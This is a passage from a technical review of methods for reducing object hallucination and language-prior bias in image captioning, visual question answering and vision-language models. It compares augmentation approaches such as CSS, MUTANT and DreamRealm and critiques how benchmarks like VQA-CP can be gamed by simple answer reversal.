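If the swaps corrected a bias towards common pairs of objects, they should have helped most with rare pairs. Biten and colleagues selected the 23.6 per cent of test photographs that contained two objects appearing together fewer than 200 times in the dataset. The models without labels had a CHAIRs about 2 points higher on these photographs than overall. Adding labels reduced CHAIRs, and the gap between the original models and those trained with updating was wider than on the full test set.

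The researchers see this as support for evening out how often objects appear together. But the gap reflects the labels as well as the swaps, and a detector that recognises a clock will help whether clocks on beaches are common or rare.

The rise in hallucination on rare pairs may also have a simpler cause. The captions probably named more objects, which gave them more chances to contain at least one error. CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that is wrong, was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on these photographs, so each object was hardly more likely to be wrong than usual.

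### The cost in caption quality

Swapping objects produces absurd sentences, so it could make a model's ordinary captions worse. The effect on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, depended on the model:

| Model | No labels | Labels only | Labels and updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 108.4 | 112.7 | 110.7 |
| AoA | 111.0 | 110.0 | 111.3 |
| UpDown, self-critical | 121.5 | 124.7 | 125.2 |
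| AoA, self-critical | 127.2 | 119.6 | 116.0 |

The clearest decline is in the last row, where AoA lost 7.6 points when it received labels and another 3.6 when it trained on swaps. After self-critical training, swapping also made its most noticeable difference in this row.

Biten and colleagues also worried that removing adjectives would make captions repetitive, so they used SPICE-U, a measure that rewards unusual and informative descriptions. Compared with labels alone, updating raised this score in two of the four cases and lowered it in the other two, always by less than a point.

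Neither measure directly shows whether a model avoids errors by leaving objects out. For example, CHAIR gives a perfect score to two models' captions for a photograph of a man on a beach with a clock. After training on swapped captions, AoA wrote "A man standing on a beach with a clock", correctly replacing its earlier "frisbee". UpDown wrote "A man standing on a beach near the ocean", which dropped its earlier "surfboard" but left out the clock.

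The swaps affected only objects. In the paper's sample captions, a model often corrected the object but kept the same verb, such as "sitting" or "running". The researchers suggest that actions would need their own augmentation.

### Later tests of the method

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of the three sampling rules. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the closest independent test in *See or Guess*, where they compared the method with their own. They applied the earlier method to three newer captioning models, covered an object in each test photograph with a black mask, and counted the captions that still named the object.

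| Model | COCO captions naming the masked object, before → after | CIDEr on ordinary COCO photographs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ClipCap | 64.1% → 64.6% | 126.9 → 115.2 |
| BLIP | 33.7% → 33.1% | 153.4 → 148.0 |
| BLIP2 | 30.3% → 30.3% | 154.2 → 135.4 |

The method did almost nothing to reduce these errors, and CIDEr fell for all three models. On masked photographs from Flickr30K, BLIP improved from 12.1 to 10.6 per cent, but the other two models did not. Three people who rated captions of 50 ordinary COCO photographs also gave all three models lower marks for overall quality after the models were trained with the method.

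This is weaker evidence than a true replication. Cao and colleagues do not specify which sampling rule they used, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Their test also differs from CHAIR because it counts only the masked object, and the shape of a mask can reveal what is behind it. Another method also did poorly in this test. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful (2022)* had reported that training a model to fill in hidden object names reduced hallucination by 17.4 per cent, but here the same training increased the error rate for all three models on COCO.

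Other researchers kept the labels and dropped the swaps. Huang (2024), in *OPCap*, gave captioning models a detector's labels along with predicted attributes such as "rounded". The benefit depended heavily on how good the model's image encoder already was:

| Image encoder | CHAIRs without labels | CHAIRs with labels and attributes |
|---|---|---|
| EffNet | 40.8 | 32.8 |
| CLIP-base | 11.1 | 10.2 |
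| CLIP-large | 6.3 | 5.8 |

The absolute gain shrank from 8.1 points with the weakest encoder to 0.5 with the strongest, as we would expect if labels mainly supply visual information that a good encoder already provides. Labels can also mislead the model, as when the detector missed a crowd in one photograph and the caption left it out. On photographs of object types that the captioning data did not cover, the CIDEr score of the CLIP-large model fell from 57.1 to 47.0 when labels were added.

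Labels can help large vision-language models without any further training. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Classifier-Free Guidance*, ran each model with and without a detector's labels in the prompt, then combined the two scores for each word:

new score = γ × score with labels + (1 − γ) × score without labels

The scores are logarithms, as in visual contrastive decoding, and γ sets the weight of the labels. CHAIRs fell in five of six models and stayed at 7.5 in the sixth, LLaVA-1.5. But LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned 60.7 per cent of the real objects, up from 40.9, so the labels helped it describe more without making more captions wrong. Perfect labels lowered CHAIRs further in all six models, while less reliable labels tended to increase hallucination.

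Training a model to locate objects has not had the same effect as giving it their names. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models? (2024)*, a model built on Llama 3 had a CHAIRi of 4.4 before such training and between 4.1 and 5.3 afterwards, depending on the version of the training. This comparison spans different models and methods, but it suggests that names help mainly by adding information while the model writes.

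Co-occurrence counts can also guide training without making the text contradict the image. *THRONE (2024)* describes training LLaVA to begin each response with a list of objects marked present or absent. The absent objects are often ones that commonly appear with those in the photograph, so the list for a beach without a surfboard might include "surfboard: absent". This training reduced hallucination in free descriptions on THRONE's own benchmark and left performance on POPE about the same.

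Better captioning models have since made the original gains look small. Biten and colleagues doubted that larger datasets or models would remove these biases, because more data from the same world would repeat the same pairings. But *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness (2023)* reports a CHAIRs of 3.1 for OFA-Large, which was first trained on 20 million image-text pairs and uses neither labels nor swapped captions. That is about half the 5.9 UpDown reached with both.

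## Altering images and questions for visual question answering

Biten and colleagues changed the captions and labels but not the photographs. In visual question answering, researchers altered the image or the question and changed the correct answer to match. They tested their methods mainly on VQA-CP, a benchmark where the usual answers differ between the training and test sets. The best method raised accuracy by more than 20 points, but most of that gain came from yes-or-no and number questions, on which a program that ignores the image can also score well. On open-ended questions, the altered data raised accuracy by about 1.5 to 4 points.

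### Masking what the answer depends on

*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called CSS. CSS builds on UpDn, a VQA model that receives one vector per detected object and one per question word, then chooses from a fixed list of answers.

Suppose the question is "What color is the man's tie?" and the answer is "green". A program alters the image in four steps:

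1. It takes the nouns from the question and answer, and keeps the detected objects whose names are closest to them in meaning.
2. It gives each of these objects a score for how strongly the probability of "green" depends on the object's vector. The score is the sum of the derivatives of that probability with respect to the numbers in the vector.
3. It raises e to the power of each score and masks the smallest group of top objects that makes up more than 65 per cent of the total. If the tie scores 2, the shirt 1 and the man 0, the three values are 7.4, 2.7 and 1. The tie alone makes up 67 per cent, so the program masks only the tie.
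4. It shows the model only the masked objects. If "green" is among the model's top answers, the program removes "green" from the correct answers for the altered image.

Often no correct answer remains, and the model must then score every answer zero. Chen and colleagues describe this target as "not green".

To alter a question, the program scores the words in the same way. It keeps the question's opening words, such as "what color", and blanks out the highest-scoring word among the rest, such as "tie". Each training example is equally likely to get an altered image or an altered question, and the model trains on both the original and the altered version.

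The model learns less from these examples than it would from a photograph of a red tie. It learns not to answer "green" when the tie is missing, but not what to answer when the tie is another colour. It could also learn to detect that objects are missing, which would not help with ordinary photographs.

### Training beside a question-only model

On VQA-CP v2, CSS added 1.5 points to plain UpDn and 6.5 points to LMH, a version of UpDn with a different training method.

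| Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.68 | 41.93 | 12.68 | 45.91 |
| UpDn with CSS | 41.16 | 43.96 | 12.78 | 47.48 |
| LMH | 52.45 | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 |
| LMH with CSS | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 |

"Other" covers every question whose answer is not yes, no or a number. Judging from the scores, these make up about 56 per cent of the test, yes-or-no questions 29 per cent and number questions 15 per cent. Yes-or-no questions therefore contributed about 4.2 of LMH's 6.5 points, and "Other" questions about 1.5.

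LMH comes from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first trained a small model to predict the answer from the type of question alone, such as "what color". They then trained the main model beside it, and combined the two predictions:

log p̂(answer) = log p(answer) + g × log b(answer) + constant

Here p is the main model's prediction, b is the question-only model's prediction, and p̂ is their combination, which the training loss uses. The main model learns to vary the non-negative weight g from one example to the next. At test time, the researchers use p alone.

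Suppose the question-only model gives "green" 0.9 and "red" 0.1, the main model gives each 0.5, and g is 1. The combined prediction is still 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0.11 for a green tie and 2.30 for a red one, whereas with the main model alone it would be 0.69 for either. Training therefore concentrates on the red ties. In the surfboard example, the question-only model would supply the prior of 60 to 1, and the main model would need to supply only the visual evidence. Discarding the question-only model would leave an even prior.

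This can overcorrect for the bias. Clark and colleagues added a misleading clue to a text task with three possible labels, and fixed g at 1. When the main model could detect that the clue was probably wrong, it learned to cancel out the other model's prediction. Used alone, the main model then gave the clue's label a probability of 22.5 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for an unbiased model. Letting g vary raised the figure to 34.5 per cent. But a model that can adjust g may set it to zero and learn the bias itself, so LMH adds a penalty that keeps the question-only model's influence strong.

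A similar overcorrection may explain why CSS helps LMH so much more than plain UpDn. When the program masks the tie, the question-only model still favours "green" by 0.9 to 0.1, so the main model must favour "red" by 0.9 to 0.1 to make the combined prediction even. The main model therefore learns to avoid the usual answer, not just to stop relying on it. This would help on VQA-CP, where the most common answer in training is usually wrong in the test set.

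One of Chen and colleagues' results fits this explanation, though they did not test it. In a version with g fixed at 1, masking objects raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.96 to 74.98 per cent but lowered it on open-ended ones from 46.25 to 45.50 per cent.

With in-domain training and testing on VQA v2, CSS lowered LMH's accuracy from 61.64 to 59.91 per cent. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points on yes-or-no questions and stayed the same on open-ended ones.

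The evidence that CSS improves grounding is weak. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the names of the most influential objects matched the nouns in the question and answer. For the single most influential object, CSS raised LMH's score from 29.67 to 33.43. A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), reported new scores for the same comparison, in which CSS lowered LMH's score from 17.81 to 16.54.

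### MUTANT: altered examples with new answers

In *MUTANT*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) tried to give each altered example a definite new answer. They made 679,749 altered examples from the VQA-CP training data, about 1.5 for each original.

| Alteration | Example | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove objects from the image | One of two people disappears, and "two" becomes "one" | 159,899 |
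| Invert an object's colour | A yellow banana turns blue, and the answer changes to match | 30,759 |
| Negate the question | "Is this bread?" (yes) becomes "Is this not bread?" (no) | 237,611 |
| Replace a word with something absent | "Is the lady holding the baby?" (yes) becomes "Is the cat holding the baby?" (no) | 146,814 |
| Blank out a word | "How many people are there?" loses "people", and "three" becomes "number" | 104,666 |

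Only 28 per cent of the examples have an altered image. To remove an object, the program cuts it out along the outline given in COCO's labels, and a second network fills the hole with plausible background. Otherwise, the shape of the hole could reveal the missing object. Removing all the relevant objects changes the answer from "yes" to "no", and removing m of n objects changes the count to n − m.

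The program changes an object's colour by inverting every pixel of the object, then looks up the nearest colour name. The researchers accepted unnatural results such as blue bananas because choosing among realistic banana colours would have required outside knowledge about likely answers.

MUTANT also changes how the model trains. One added loss brings the model's representation of the image and question close to the word vector of the correct answer, so that the model learns something about what "yellow" means. Another component predicts the type of question and treats every answer of the right type as possible, however rare it was in training. The third addition compares an original example with its altered copy:

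loss = | similarity of the two correct answers − similarity of the two predicted answers |

If removing a person changes the correct answer from "two" to "one", the prediction should change by a similar amount.

Gokhale and colleagues applied MUTANT to UpDn and the pretrained LXMERT. They also trained each model on the altered data without these additions. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2.

| Version | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
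|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| UpDn, altered data only | 50.16 | 61.45 | 35.87 | 50.14 |
| UpDn, full MUTANT | 61.72 | 88.90 | 49.68 | 50.78 |
| LXMERT | 46.23 | 42.84 | 18.91 | 55.51 |
| LXMERT, altered data only | 59.69 | 73.19 | 32.85 | 59.29 |
| LXMERT, full MUTANT | 69.52 | 93.15 | 67.17 | 57.78 |

The altered data account for slightly less than half of UpDn's 22-point gain, and the changes to training account for the rest. About 88 per cent of the gain came from yes-or-no and number questions. On open-ended questions, the altered data added 4.1 points and the training changes only 0.6. For LXMERT, the training changes lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by 1.5 points.

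The altered images alone did not improve LXMERT's score on open-ended questions. With only the altered images and the full training method, it scored 53.80 per cent on these questions, compared with 55.51 per cent for the original model. With only the altered questions, it scored 56.09 per cent.

The test contains no negated questions, yet accuracy on yes-or-no questions more than doubled for both models. Negation may have helped simply by balancing the answers. If 98 of 100 training questions beginning "Is this" have the answer "no", adding a negated copy of each gives 100 "no" and 100 "yes" answers. A model can no longer guess well from those two words, even if it learns nothing more about images.

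Unlike CSS, MUTANT worked worse with LMH than without it. Adding LMH lowered UpDn's score from 61.72 to 55.38 and LXMERT's from 69.52 to 63.85. Gokhale and colleagues suggest that LMH also removes useful associations, such as the one between "what sport" and the names of sports. UpDn's results support this, since its accuracy fell by 9.8 points on open-ended questions but rose by 2.1 on yes-or-no questions.

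### Scoring well by guessing

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that a high score on VQA-CP can mean little. For many types of question, answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the reverse of those in training, so the most common training answers are rare in the test.

They wrote a program that exploits this without reading the image or more than the first few words of the question. It counts how often each answer follows those words in training, then guesses with probabilities proportional to 1 divided by the count. If "no" was nine times as common as "yes", the program answers "yes" nine times out of ten. (It leaves out very rare answers, which would otherwise dominate the guesses.)

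The program scored 83.25 per cent on yes-or-no questions, 49.30 on number questions and 0.02 on the rest. LMH with CSS had scored almost the same on the first two types, 84.37 and 49.42. Its scores on these questions therefore cannot show that it was using the image, though it may not have been guessing.

A simple classifier can tell with more than 99 per cent accuracy which type of answer a question needs. A system could therefore easily guess on yes-or-no and number questions and use plain UpDn for the others. Based on the scores above, it would get about 57 per cent overall, less than two points below LMH with CSS.

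Another of their programs used a trained VQA model but excluded its top answer. On a yes-or-no question, this usually means giving the opposite answer. Accuracy on those questions rose from 42.98 to 82.44 per cent.

The published scores of CSS and MUTANT give another reason for caution. LMH with CSS scored 84.37 per cent on yes-or-no questions in VQA-CP but 73.25 per cent in VQA v2, where training and test answers match. LXMERT with MUTANT also scored higher on VQA-CP than on VQA v2, with 93.15 against 89.01 per cent on yes-or-no questions and 67.17 against 54.21 per cent on number questions. Better vision should help on both tests, but it would not by itself make the one with reversed answers easier. Some of the difference may arise because the two tests contain different selections of questions.

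### Tuning on the test and losses out of sight

VQA-CP has no official validation set, the separate questions that researchers normally use to choose a model's settings, so most researchers used the test set instead. Clark and colleagues acknowledged using it to set the strength of LMH's penalty, and called this an important caveat. In their results, the penalty raised accuracy on number questions in VQA-CP from 14.61 to 31.12 per cent, but lowered overall accuracy on VQA v2 from 63.26 to 56.35 per cent.

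Choosing settings by their test score favours those that most strongly reverse the training answers, even if nobody intends this. An out-of-distribution test is meant to imitate a situation in which the new statistics are unknown.

A second common practice hid how much a method could damage ordinary performance. To check for such damage, researchers usually trained a new copy of the model on VQA v2 and tested it there. But VQA v2's paired images make its training answers more balanced, so a method that works by reversing a skewed distribution has much less to reverse and does less harm.

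Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately simple method. They copied the training questions, paired each copy with a random image, and penalised the model for giving the original answer. They also held out 8,000 VQA-CP training questions to measure in-domain accuracy without retraining.

| Strength of the penalty | VQA-CP test | Held-out VQA-CP training questions | After retraining, on VQA v2 |
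|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 38.82 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| 5 | 51.15 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| 12 | 55.37 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

At a strength of 5, the loss is 0.7 points on the usual check and 5.5 on the held-out questions. At 12, the losses are 2.7 and 10.5 points. A program that never identifies the important object in a photograph gained more than 16 points on VQA-CP, far more than CSS added to plain UpDn.

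This makes the 1.7-point drop that CSS caused in LMH's accuracy on VQA v2 hard to interpret, because the in-domain loss of the model trained on VQA-CP may be larger. Even after retraining, MUTANT lowered LXMERT's accuracy on VQA v2 from 74.16 to 70.24 per cent overall, and from 65.14 to 59.96 per cent on open-ended questions. The 5.2-point loss on open-ended questions is more than twice the 2.3 points that LXMERT gained on such questions in VQA-CP.

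Gokhale and colleagues also tested their VQA-CP-trained LXMERT model on ordinary VQA questions without retraining it. It scored 67.63 per cent overall and 88.56 on yes-or-no questions. A model that only reversed its training answers would have done much worse, because the answers in this test are not reversed. The test answers are not skewed like the training answers either, so the result doesn't measure the loss that Teney and colleagues describe.

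### Gains without better grounding

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found a similar problem in methods that train a model to use the right part of the image. One method, HINT, uses maps of where people looked when they answered the question, and another, SCR, uses written explanations to identify the important regions. In their tests, HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent, and SCR to 49.1.

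The researchers then trained the same models to rely on the regions that people had *not* looked at. The scores were 48.0 and 49.2. With random regions, the scores were 48.1 and 49.1, and choosing new random regions in every round of training made almost no difference. None of these variations scored significantly differently from the original methods.

Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0 per cent for UpDn to 73.9 for HINT and 75.9 for SCR. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that HINT and SCR acted as regularisation, stopping the model from fitting the training data so closely, including its usual answers. To test this, they added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1 per cent of the training questions gave 48.9 per cent accuracy on VQA-CP without any information about where in the image to look.

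HINT and SCR improved grounding slightly. But the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions only 30 per cent of the time for HINT and 20 per cent for SCR.

Shrestha and colleagues did not test CSS, but its usual target for an altered example is also zero for every answer. The obvious comparison is with a version that masks objects at random. The closest available evidence comes from CSST, the successor that Chen and colleagues introduced in their follow-up paper. CSST masks overlapping objects as well, because the vector for a man's shirt may also contain information about his tie. It also adds a contrastive loss, which compares each example with others:

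- The model's prediction should resemble its prediction for another example with the same type of question and the same answer.
- The prediction should differ from those for unsuitable examples, such as copies of that other example with the important object or word masked.

The researchers compared different kinds of unsuitable examples for the contrastive loss. LMH with the improved masking scored 59.54 per cent on VQA-CP v2 without this loss. It scored 60.74 with unsuitable examples made by pairing questions and images at random or by choosing an example with a different answer, 61.13 with carefully masked ones, and 61.66 with both kinds. Careful masking therefore beat the random choices by only 0.4 points, and each score came from a single run.

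### A test without reversed answers

Chen and colleagues also used GQA-OOD, a benchmark that keeps its ordinary training data and reports accuracy separately for test questions with rare answers. A method can't succeed there by reversing the training answers, because common answers are still common in the test. CSST's contrastive loss has a local version that compares only the probability of the correct answer and a global version that compares the probabilities of all answers.

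| Model | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD, rare answers | GQA-OOD, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.68 | 42.90 | 46.96 |
| UpDn with CSS | 41.16 | 43.27 | 47.03 |
| UpDn with CSST (local) | 56.55 | 43.37 | 47.25 |
| LMH | 52.45 | 40.73 | 43.96 |
| LMH with CSS | 58.95 | 41.49 | 43.10 |
| LMH with CSST (local) | 55.38 | 44.31 | 47.93 |
| LMH with CSST (global) | 61.66 | 42.90 | 45.42 |

The local version of CSST added 16.9 points to UpDn on VQA-CP and 0.5 points on rare answers in GQA-OOD. LMH with the global version scored highest on VQA-CP, but on GQA-OOD it did no better than plain UpDn on rare answers and did worse overall. LMH with the local version did best on GQA-OOD, beating plain UpDn by 1.4 points on rare answers and 1.0 overall.

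The two benchmarks use different questions, so the gains need not be the same size. But if CSST had greatly improved how UpDn uses the image, UpDn should have improved more on GQA-OOD.

### Changing the priors that the test holds fixed

In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) object to comparing augmentation methods with other methods on VQA-CP. The benchmark was meant to test whether a model can learn from skewed answers without memorising them. In their view, methods such as CSS and MUTANT "explicitly change the training priors", so they make the problem easier instead of solving it.

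Their own method, CF-VQA, leaves the data alone. It trains a question-only branch beside the main model and keeps both for the test, then subtracts the branch's contribution:

final score = score with question and image − score with question alone

With UpDn, CF-VQA raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 53.55 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues compared CF-VQA, as a correction for language priors, with pretrained transformers, whose accuracy fell much further from VQA v2 to VQA-CP. But CF-VQA's scores by question type make that comparison less impressive. In Niu and colleagues' results, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 82.51 per cent on VQA v2 to 91.15 on VQA-CP, while its accuracy fell from 43.96 to 13.03 on number questions and from 54.30 to 44.97 on open-ended ones. A method can therefore benefit from the reversed answers even if it leaves the training data unchanged.

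How much the objection matters depends on what the test is for. If researchers want to know whether a model can resist a skewed dataset, adding examples that remove the skew defeats the purpose. But if they want to know whether data augmentation can remove a language prior, changing the training answers is the method they are testing.

Gokhale and colleagues reply that MUTANT uses no knowledge of the test answers. They compared the answers to questions beginning "how many", "what sport" and "what color". In all three cases, the altered data resembled the VQA-CP training data and not the test data, apart from new category answers such as "number". This is good evidence that test answers did not leak into training, but the comparison leaves out yes-or-no questions, where negation would even out the answers. MUTANT also uses the type of question to tell the model which answers are possible regardless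 of their frequency, and VQA-CP's builders used the same types to separate the training data from the test data.

Open-ended questions avoid most of these problems, because they have too many possible answers for guessing to succeed. Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods only on these questions. On them, CSS improved UpDn by 1.6 points and LMH by 2.7, and MUTANT's altered data improved UpDn by 4.1 and LXMERT by 3.8. Some of these gains may still come from longer training or regularisation, since neither paper included a control with the same number of meaningless alterations.

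*Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (2023), which argues for a competing approach, points out that augmentation also requires someone to anticipate the bias. MUTANT, for example, changes objects, colours and wording, so it might not correct an association between a type of room and an activity. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) therefore proposes a benchmark with several out-of-distribution tests, each for a different shortcut, so that a method designed for one of them can't do well on all. Researchers still rely on VQA-CP, however, and *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes the dataset's two versions as the main benchmarks for bias in VQA models.

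### Learning from the difference between two images

Most augmentation methods mix altered examples in with the originals without indicating which ones belong together. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) uses these pairings. If two images differ only in the tie, the model's score for "green" should depend on the numbers that describe the tie, not those that describe the background.

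Their extra loss compares two directions in the space of input numbers. One, g, is the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the model's score for the correct answer fastest. The other, d, runs from one member of the pair to the other:

loss = 1 − (g · d) ÷ (length of g × length of d)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The loss is 0 when the directions match and 1 when they are at right angles.

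For VQA-CP, the researchers masked the parts of each image that people had looked at and set every answer to zero. Only about 7 per cent of the training questions had the necessary records of where people looked. Unlike most others, they set aside 8,000 training questions for choosing settings and measuring in-domain accuracy. One experiment used open-ended questions alone:

| Training | In-domain | VQA-CP test | Test with only relevant regions visible |
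|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 54.7 | 43.3 | 40.6 |
| With altered images | 55.9 | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| With altered images and the extra loss | 56.1 | 44.7 | 38.3 |

The altered images improved accuracy by 1.2 points in-domain and 1.7 points on VQA-CP. These gains are small, but they are better evidence than a much larger gain on VQA-CP alone, because reversing the training answers would have lowered the in-domain score. The random-image method, also trained on open-ended questions alone, gained 2.0 points on VQA-CP but lost 2.3 in-domain. The extra loss term made little difference on the first two tests and lowered accuracy on the third. The third test hides distracting parts of the image, which should make it easier for a model that uses the relevant parts.

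The method did better on a task without questions, in which a model must identify which of COCO's 80 kinds of object are in a photograph. The pairs came from an existing set of edited photographs, in which a network had removed an object and filled in the background, leaving, for example, a surfboard with nobody on it. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the objects that are present above those that are absent.

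| Training | Original photographs | Edited photographs | Edited, with new combinations of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| With edited photographs | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| With edited photographs and the extra loss | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| The same, with pairs chosen at random | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

The last row is a kind of control that the studies of CSS and MUTANT lack. Random pairs gave no benefit, so the improvement from the extra loss came from matching each original with its edited copy, not from regularisation alone. Scores on original photographs also rose, so the model improved on unusual scenes without losing in-domain accuracy.

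The edited photographs themselves helped much more with edited test images in general (5.9 points) than with combinations of objects that never occurred in training (1.2 points). A model may also learn to recognise traces left by the editing network, since the same network produced the training and test images. Testing on unedited photographs of unusual scenes would rule this out.

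## Training large models on altered images and responses

Most of the altered images in the previous section were missing something. A program could hide a man's green tie but could not easily make it red, so the model learned only what not to answer. Image-editing tools can now make the tie red, and language models can write questions and answers about the edited image.

Researchers either fine-tune a model on these examples, as they would on ordinary data, or use them for preference training, in which the model learns to give a better response a higher probability than a worse one.

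Both methods have greatly reduced the number of captions that name absent objects, but the available comparisons suggest that most of this reduction did not require altered images. The altered images made a clearer difference on questions about small details and on test images that resembled the training edits.

### Questions about absent objects

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, found that existing vision-language models tended to answer "yes" to almost any question. Nearly all of the models' training questions were about things in the picture. To build a new dataset, LRV-Instruction, the researchers had GPT-4 write more than 400,000 instructions with short answers. GPT-4 received human descriptions of about 21 regions in each photograph, but not the photograph itself. Some instructions matched the image.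 Others mentioned an absent object, gave an object in the image the wrong property, or contained a factual error such as a wrong name.

They used this data to train mPLUG-Owl, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions rose from 52 to 86 per cent when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 60 to 65 per cent when they were objects that often accompany the ones in the picture. The original scores were close to the 50 per cent that a model gets by always answering "yes". The training seems to have corrected that bias but left much of the association between objects in place. Accuracy on GQA, an ordinary question-answering test, rose from 41 to 64 per cent, so the training did not reduce general ability.

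Training can also create the opposite habit, answering "no" too readily. When every training example was negative, the model answered at least 90 per cent of the negative test questions correctly but only 10 per cent of the positive ones. With equal numbers of each, it answered 92 per cent of the positive questions correctly and more than 80 per cent of the negative ones. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) notes that models trained on such data can learn to respond "No" to misleading instructions. Even with equal numbers, a model could learn to answer "no" from the wording alone, because GPT-4 may word its false questions differently from its true ones.

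Automatic generation also introduces errors. Ten experts checked 500 of the examples and judged 85 per cent of the answers acceptable. *RLHF-V* (2023) warns that training on incorrect descriptions in effect teaches a model to hallucinate. Even ordinary image augmentation can cause this, because cropping a photograph may remove an object that the caption still mentions.

HalluciDoctor, another method from 2023, added rare pairings of objects to the images themselves. *DAMA* (2025) describes both it and LRV-Instruction as ways of cleaning and curating training data.

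### Making the wrong answer true

Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *DreamRealm*, build each altered image around a mistake that the model already tends to make. They compare this to correcting a child who mistakes medicine tablets for sweets. A parent says that these are not sweets, but also shows the child what sweets look like. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. The model answers questions about photographs, and the program keeps those that it gets wrong. The model answers these again several times with more randomness. The program adds further wrong answers by varying the property in question, such as a number or a direction.
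2. The program ranks the wrong answers by the average log-probability that the model gives to their tokens, and keeps the highest. For a photograph of three elephants, the top two were "4" and "2".
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro plans a small edit that would make the wrong answer true, and GPT-Image-2 carries it out.
4. Gemini checks that the edit worked, looks plausible and left the rest of the picture alone. For some questions, it must also answer from the new image without being told the intended answer.
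5. People check each image with its answer, then compare all the images for the same question. They remove any pair whose answer also fits another image.

Of the 142,647 candidates that reached the editing stage, about 30 per cent (43,483) ended up in the dataset. Editing produced 137,097 images, so most of the losses came later. Some rejected images were probably duplicates or uncertain cases rather than clear mistakes, but the figures suggest that a fully automatic pipeline would keep many unsuitable examples. Human review was quick, at 500 examples an hour, or about seven seconds each.

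### Matching answers to images

Ordinary fine-tuning would only raise the probability of the right answer for each image. DreamRealm adds two comparisons. Suppose that answer a₁ is right for image I₁ and answer a₂ is right for image I₂. For one-token answers, the two extra losses for the first pair are:

answer comparison = −log [ p(a₁ | I₁) ÷ ( p(a₁ | I₁) + p(a₂ | I₁) ) ]

image comparison = −log [ p(a₁ | I₁) ÷ ( p(a₁ | I₁) + p(a₁ | I₂) ) ]

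The first loss favours the right answer over the wrong one for the same image, and the second favours the right image over the wrong one for the same answer. Training averages each loss over all the pairs for a question, multiplies it by 0.5 and adds it to the ordinary loss.

The image comparison is useful because changing the language prior cannot reduce it. Suppose a model ignores the image and always gives "3" a probability of 0.2 and "4" a probability of 0.6. Its answer comparison, averaged over one picture of three elephants and one of four, is 0.84. Making the two answers equally likely would lower this to 0.69. The image comparison is 0.69 in both cases, and it can fall only if the model gives the same answer different probabilities for different images.

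Cui and colleagues trained three open models, each on edits based on its own mistakes. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, for example, on 27,038 edited images made from 12,340 originals. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, correct answers | 71.6 → 80.0 | 61.3 → 73.1 | 71.0 → 74.2 |
| MMVP, both images of a pair correct | 63.3 → 74.7 | 56.0 → 59.3 | 53.3 → 56.7 |
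| AMBER, yes-or-no accuracy | 88.3 → 91.0 | 85.2 → 86.1 | 88.8 → 89.0 |
| CV-Bench-2D, basic visual skills | 82.2 → 82.9 | 75.4 → 75.9 | 78.6 → 77.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers | 47.9 → 27.1 | 38.5 → 30.2 | 34.4 → 27.1 |
| CHAIRs, captions with an absent object | 30.3 → 8.7 | 13.3 → 11.7 | 12.0 → 15.3 |

Qwen3.5-9B improved most on every test except HallusionBench, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved more. InternVL3.5 got worse on two of the six tests. Several of the tests are small. InternVL3.5 improved on MMVP by 5 pairs out of 150, and its CHAIRs rose by 10 captions out of 300. The main Qwen3.5 results come from the second of three rounds of training, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose it.

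### How much the edits contributed

Cui and colleagues ran more controls than most studies of this kind, all on Qwen3.5-9B. "Matching" in the table means training with both comparisons.

| Training | HallusionBench | MMVP pairs | CV-Bench-2D | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 63.3 | 82.2 | 30.3 |
| Original images, ordinary fine-tuning | 62.2 | 62.7 | 79.6 | 11.0 |
| Random edits, matching | 70.8 | 69.3 | 80.4 | 8.0 |
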